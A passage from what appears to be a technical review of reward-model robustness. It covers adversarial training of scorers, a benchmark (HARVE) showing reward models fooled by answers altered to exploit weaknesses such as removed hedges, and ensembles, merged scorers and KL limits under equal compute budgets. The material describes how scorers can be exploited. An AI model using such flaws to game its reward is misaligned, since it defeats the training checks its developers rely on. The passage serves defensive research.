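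*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters using reward models with and without adversarial training. The language models that used the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The judge's preferences didn't differ significantly between medium and high amounts of adversarial training. Part of the benefit may come from the language models changing less, which weaker selection would also achieve. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting point would separate this effect from any other benefit of adversarial training.

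The hard part of adversarial training is covering enough kinds of flaw. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit typical weaknesses. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs, but every model had at least one weak category. When the altered answer had its hedges removed, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time and another 40 percent. Larger models were not always better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Yu and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every way of exploiting a scorer. Adversarial training can still correct an error that a whole ensemble shares, if someone finds text that triggers it and labels that text correctly.

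### Combinations and equal budgets

All four safeguards can work alongside an ensemble. HedgeTune needs only a score, which could be the ensemble's mean. When Ramé and colleagues used merged scorers, the best KL penalty was smaller than with a single scorer, so a better scorer allows a looser limit but still needs one. A penalty on unfamiliar text could be subtracted from the ensemble's mean, adding a warning that doesn't depend on disagreement between members. One could also merge several fine-tuned scorers for each of five pretrained models and keep the five merged scorers separate. This would preserve the differences from pretraining while requiring only five scorers to be run. Text that one member rates highly and the others don't is an easy source of candidates for adversarial training, though it won't reveal errors that all the members share.

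Few studies compare methods using equal computing power. Fu and Xue report both speed and quality, but didn't give their merged scorer the computing time it had saved. Yu and colleagues' main experiments compare the penalty with a plain reward model, but a fair comparison would use an ensemble of two or three. Eisenstein and colleagues come closest to equal computing power. Their five scorers of 770 million parameters each roughly matched one scorer of 3 billion, with only 28 percent more parameters in total.

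The money could also pay for more drafts. In the cost example at the start of this section, 64 drafts with five small scorers cost as much as 87 drafts with one. Under Afrin and Shihab's model with a correlation of 0.6, the five scorers would choose a draft with an expected quality of 1.81, compared with 1.74 for one scorer. A merged scorer that kept the full benefit of averaging could rate 87 drafts and reach 1.90.

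If the scorers are as large as the base model, the same compute is enough for 192 drafts with one scorer, and the single scorer gives the better result, 1.93. But this calculation is based on very large errors being rare. If they aren't, the extra drafts mainly raise the chance of finding one.
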